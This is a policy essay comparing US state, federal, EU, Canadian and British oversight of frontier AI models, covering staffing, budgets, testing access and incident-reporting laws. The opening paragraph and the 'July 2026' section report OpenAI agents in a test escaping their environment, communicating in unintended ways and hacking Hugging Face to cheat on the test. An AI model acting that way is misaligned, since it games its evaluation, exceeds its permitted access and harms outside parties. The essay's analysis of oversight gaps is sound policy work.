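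In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending the reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The choice makes sense because the New York office that will receive the reports belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Narayan is mainly concerned about models that companies use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into an outside company. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model.

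The proposal would not need a new statute, but existing law would have to allow New York's office to share confidential reports with officials in other states. Each of those states would also need to be able to keep the reports secret under its own law. Otherwise, someone refused a report by New York could get it from another state, and companies would have a reason to put as little as possible in writing.

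Sharing incident reports among states would cost far less than having every state demand its own. It might also help New York, whose new office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Specialists in California might spot something in a report that New York's staff had missed. The benefit would be small if the other states had nobody able to interpret the reports. A platform also cannot share incidents that the law does not require companies to report.

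### What division costs

Duplicated work burdens both companies and regulators. California and New York require developers of frontier models to write safety documents about much the same dangers. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that a second law on the same risks creates more friction, however similar its wording. The Carnegie Endowment replies that New York's law harmonises directly with California's instead of adding to a patchwork. Companies can probably reuse most of their paperwork, which supports Carnegie's view. But regulators in both states still have to review it, and neither state has many people who can assess it.

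The California and New York laws, like the Illinois law, let developers meet some state duties by following equivalent or stricter federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. These clauses could remove much of the duplication once such standards exist. A clause letting one state accept another's review would help sooner.

Gaps in coverage may do more harm than duplicated work. The privacy consortium covers 11 states, and a multistate action protects people elsewhere only if the company agrees to change its practices nationwide. Each office may also assume that another is handling a case. The Character.AI coalition avoided this problem because the bankruptcy was public and had fixed deadlines. A biased hiring tool creates no such public event or deadline, so dozens of offices could each hold one complaint about it without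 knowing about the others.

Whether companies can avoid strict oversight by basing themselves somewhere lenient depends on how the law assigns cases. They can gain from doing so under EU data protection law, because the location of a company's main establishment determines its lead authority. But companies also choose Ireland for its taxes and English-speaking workforce, so their presence there is weak evidence that they wanted a lenient regulator. American states and Canadian provinces generally protect their own residents wherever the company is based, which is why Clearview could not escape British Columbia's order by leaving the province. Similarly, an AI company that moved from California to Texas would not be free of California's consumer protection law.

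A weak authority does the most damage when other authorities have to wait for it to act. A slow lead authority can delay protection for the whole EU, whereas an American state attorney general can sue even if those in other states do nothing. If a company finds it cheaper to sell one product everywhere, the strictest active state may set the level of protection for the whole country. A company that can easily treat each state's residents differently has no such reason to extend that protection, so people in states with passive regulators get less of it.

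### What division gains

Divided authority lets governments try different rules and copy the ones that work. CSIS finds that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities with the three state frontier laws. So far, though, legislators have mostly copied the text of other laws without evidence of their effects. California's frontier law had been in force for less than a year when Congress began to borrow from it, which is too little time to learn whether it prevents harm.

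The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT was a better experiment because four offices applied different laws to the same evidence. Legislators can see that the consent rules in British Columbia and Alberta led to a stricter result than the federal act did. They could not have made this comparison if a single national regulator had applied a single law.

Dividing oversight among many regulators also provides a backstop when one of them stops enforcing. State attorneys general continued cases that the CFPB abandoned, and Massachusetts won a lending settlement on the disparate-impact theory that federal agencies have largely given up. These offices could act because they did not need federal permission. A system that pools decisions too tightly would lose this backstop, because one reluctant authority could hold back all the others.

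Multistate settlements reach people whose own regulator did nothing, and they often combine money for consumers with orders to change a company's behaviour, as NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* (2021) explains. Benesch reports that 44 attorneys general have written jointly to major AI companies about children's safety. Signing a letter takes almost no work, however, and the letter binds nobody. To get a settlement, a coalition needs evidence that the company takes seriously, and at least one of its offices must have the staff to gather it.

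## Whether any level can oversee the most advanced AI

State offices can share lawyers and documents, but that does not help much if none of them is allowed to examine the model, which is usually the case with frontier models. A developer can use a new model internally for months before the public hears of it. Officials would want to know before its release whether it could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon.

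Overseeing one of the most advanced AI models takes five things that a case about a hiring tool rarely requires: access to the model before release, specialists who can test it, computing power for the tests, a secure way to handle the results, and authority to delay or restrict the model. No public body in the United States, Canada or the European Union has all five.

Testing a frontier model takes much more work than comparing pass rates. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, so testers must try different software set-ups to learn what the model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or failed only because the question was faulty.

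Computing power matters because a model may succeed at a dangerous task only occasionally. Suppose it breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts. A laboratory that has the computing power for only ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, while one that can run 200 has a 98% chance. The first laboratory would probably conclude that the model cannot break in.

Test results can be dangerous too, since a report on how to make a model write attack code would also help attackers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that commercial cloud services may not be secure enough for tests that involve powerful models and sensitive data.

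| Body | Access before release | Specialists | Computing power | Handling of secrets | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements | Strong but few | Limited by a small budget | Other agencies run the classified tests | None |
| EU AI Office | Early notice and reports; can request access | 36 to 40 people in its safety unit | Unclear | Unclear | Can restrict a model and fine its developer |
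| Canada's safety institute | Voluntary | Mostly researchers it funds | Unclear | Unclear | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | More than three times CAISI's staff | Priority use of national supercomputers | Works with the national cyber security agency | None |
| New York | Written reports only | One full-time hire by September 2026 | Does not test models | Confidential channel for risk summaries | Fines only |
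| California | Written reports only | Unclear | Does not test models | Reports exempt from public records law | Fines only |

### CAISI has testers but no powers

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, depends on the goodwill of AI companies and the White House. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. Its head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, according to Transformer, was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend). But the centre's findings do not bind the companies or other federal agencies.

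Congress provided $10 million of CAISI's roughly $15 million for fiscal 2026, and the rest came from a $10 million loan spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the budget as $10 million, which is probably only the money from Congress.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic tests for the most serious risks, and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI spent nothing on other staff or computing time. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to spend more, but its $84 million estimate is close to what Britain spends on a similar body. The White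 House has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before the spring's jump in models' hacking ability.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the Commerce Department said it had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary and expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November CAISI still had no permanent head, and the director of its parent institute was filling in.

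By then the administration had renamed the centre to include "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Closer ties could do both, but independent findings serve the public better than influential ones that officials have altered.

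In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, so for now the public cannot see the findings. Some assessments could reasonably be kept secret because they may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed, but a halt on all publication also hides results that would help people protect themselves. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He noted that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. The halt also affects state regulators, since an attorney general with no testers could have used a CAISI report to justify demanding a company's records.

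An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave some of the most sensitive testing to other agencies. According to Budd, it requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd mentions no role for CAISI here, although Transformer reports that it may play a "crucial" part in separate voluntary standards.

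The NSA is a sensible choice for testing hacking ability, because it has deep expertise in cybersecurity and long experience handling secrets. But this process does not measure whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. CISA, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, was also badly placed to start. The Institute for Progress reports that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, weeks after the company released it to selected organisations.

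The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework was demanding or whether companies were following it.

The US government can already delay a model. It used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI can test models and federal officials can restrict them, but no law ties those restrictions to the test results. Nobody would have to act if CAISI found a serious danger, and the Commerce Department could block a model that CAISI considered safe. A House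 bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put CAISI's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, but would not give it power over companies.

### The EU has powers but few testers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the powers that CAISI lacks. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can fine a company just for refusing to provide information. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while New York's frontier law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation.

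The Office also learns about models earlier than market inspectors learn about most products. A developer must notify the Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also submit a framework for managing risks and, by the time of a model's release, a report on its tests and safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. A signatory acting in good faith may submit its report up to 15 working days late, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before officials receive the report.

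The code lets developers choose the tests and safeguards they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art". That makes sense while test methods are changing quickly. But to challenge a developer's choice, an official has to know the field well enough to explain why a different test would have been better.

The Office probably has too few people who can do this. In late 2025 it had 125 staff across six units, including one that promotes AI for social good. The safety unit had 36 people when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The independent experts who led the drafting of the code had called for 100 in that unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. METR, a private organisation that tests models mainly for the risks of autonomous action, has 30 staff for that narrower job.

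Pay is a large part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Yearly base salary in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, with some above 724,000 |

The company figures come partly from salary websites and leave out shares, which can be worth a great deal. Britain is the most useful comparison, because the bottom of its salary range is higher than the top of the EU's. The EU could raise its pay to the British level without trying to match OpenAI's. Commission hiring is also slow, and pressure to balance nationalities has made posts harder to fill.

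Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for obtaining the computing power that serious tests require. The Office can appoint outside experts, which would help with both problems, but it would still need someone who can choose them and judge their work. Its powers over these models are only four months old, so nobody can yet say how well it will use them.

### Canada's institute and the British model

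Canada's federal government announced an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. The institute studies the risks of advanced AI by funding university researchers and working through the federal government's research council. It cannot require developers to hand over a model or delay its release. Its budget of about C$10 million a year is enough for useful research, but not for regularly testing every major model.

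The UK's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, or just under $90 million. On either estimate, it spends more than ten times as much as the Canadian institute.

The British institute's testing has also produced more public results. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. This is weaker evidence that CAISI's testing failed than that the British testing succeeded, because CAISI may have found weaknesses it could not publish.

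The British institute has no more legal power than CAISI, but it seems to have more influence in government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the government's National Cyber Security Centre. Companies also have a reason to cooperate, because free testing by skilled people can reveal faults before criminals find them.

Because access is voluntary, a company might withdraw its cooperation when it most wants to hide something, or give testers only a few days with a model before launch. The British institute could complain but could not delay the release. Britain has shown that a government can build a capable testing team in a few years, but it has not shown that voluntary access will survive a serious dispute.

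### New York and California collect reports

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of the risks from using their models internally.

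A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours.

The state's Department of Financial Services has a new office, DIGIT, to receive these documents and write further rules. DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler. That is good experience for setting up a reporting system, but DIGIT will need other people to judge whether a developer has tested its model properly. DIGIT also has other work, since National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes its planned role as overseeing the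 state's AI and digital technology laws in general.

DIGIT's funding is unusually secure because the act makes large developers share the full cost of administering it (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). If ten companies registered and the work cost $6 million a year, an equal split would come to $600,000 each, or 0.12% of revenue for the smallest of them. Colorado's attorney general has no such income and got no new staff to enforce the state's AI act. New York can largely no longer claim that it cannot afford specialists, although DIGIT still has to find them.

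Companies have been able to register since 10 November. A large developer that operates in New York without registering can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would be a small sum for a company of that size.

The attorney general, Letitia James, brings the more serious cases. She can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to report, makes materially false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework. On 17 November she announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reports that the unit's incoming leader, Cristy Phillips, comes from the office's economic justice division and that hiring has begun. James's office has publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development.

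California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and has the same thresholds. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. No enforcement case under SB 53 had become widely known by early December 2026, but much of the reporting is confidential, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of whether companies are complying.

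The thresholds also leave some capable models out. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ would therefore probably face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside both states' frontier laws. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that developers were finding other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. Laws based mainly on the scale of training could miss those gains. The states' revenue threshold makes it easier to identify the largest developers, but a small company with a very capable model would escape the heaviest duties.

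### What the law reached in July 2026

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Stan reports that the models, which included OpenAI's flagship, Sol, did it to cheat on the test. OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly, but it is doubtful that any of the laws described here required it to tell a regulator.

The EU's AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but that duty is much clearer for a released model than for one still in testing. The AI Office also could not yet use its new enforcement powers, which took effect less than two weeks later.

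New York's law was not in force either, and its definition of a critical safety incident might not have covered the July hack. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and there is no sign that the hack caused any. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that its models attacked another company but did not deceive OpenAI. California's definition, which did apply in July, is very similar.

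Legislators could close this gap at little expense by requiring a report whenever a model gets out of a test environment or breaks into someone else's computers, even if no one is hurt. Companies would have to file more reports, some of them about trivial events, but regulators can learn the most from near misses, with the least harm. Without testing the model, a lawyer could check whether a company met the reporting deadline.

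### What regulators can do now

With their present staff, New York and California can collect incident reports, penalise false statements and make companies disclose their safety plans. A lawyer could start a case from the documents alone if, for example, a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model but its next transparency report names no outside tester. An employee's complaint, or a weakness published by the British institute, could also show that a company's statement was false.

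Checking whether a company's tests were good enough is much harder. A developer might truthfully report that its model failed to break into a test network in ten attempts. Without specialists, computing power and access to the model, a state official could not find out what would have happened in 200 attempts. The EU's AI Office could request the model and run the extra attempts itself, but 36 people could do this for only a few models at a time. The British institute is better equipped, but it can test a model only if the company gives it access. The outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire may help, but only if government testers check their work.

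Continuous monitoring is further away, especially for AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act relies too heavily on reports that companies file before release. An employer might start by using an agent only to sort job applications, then let it search applicants' social media and send rejections by itself. The model would be the same, but the agent could do much more harm, and a report filed before the model's release would contain little about that added risk.

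When an agent causes harm, investigators may struggle to find out why. The model, the system built on it and the tools it uses may come from three companies, and the AI Act places few duties on companies that supply only tools. A developer must report a serious incident once someone can establish a causal link to its model or system, but each company may hold only part of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information the Act already requires, which would help investigators connect incidents in different countries. Narayan's proposal to share New York's reports would help in a similar way in the United States, but neither proposal would let regulators see what an agent is currently doing.

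### Do transparency laws need many staff?

Supporters of New York's and California's laws can reply that the states do not need a large staff because they never set out to test models. Few companies are big enough to face the heaviest duties. Suppose ten register in New York, and each files one framework, four quarterly summaries and reports on five new models a year. Three people could carefully read the resulting 100 documents, or about two a week. Journalists, researchers and competitors will also read the public ones, at no cost to the state.

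A good defence of the current laws is that they make companies put their safety plans in writing, and a company that breaks a published promise takes a legal risk. A small office with good lawyers can enforce such a law much better than a law that required it to decide whether a model was safe.

The reply is weaker for documents that the public never sees. Competitors and journalists can't point out what is missing from the quarterly summaries, which cover the risks of models that companies use internally. DIGIT's staff have to notice any gaps themselves, and a compliance lawyer may not know which dangerous ability a company has failed to test for. Two or three experienced testers could make a large difference, even if they never ran a model, because they would know what to ask. New York can charge the developers for the testers' salaries.
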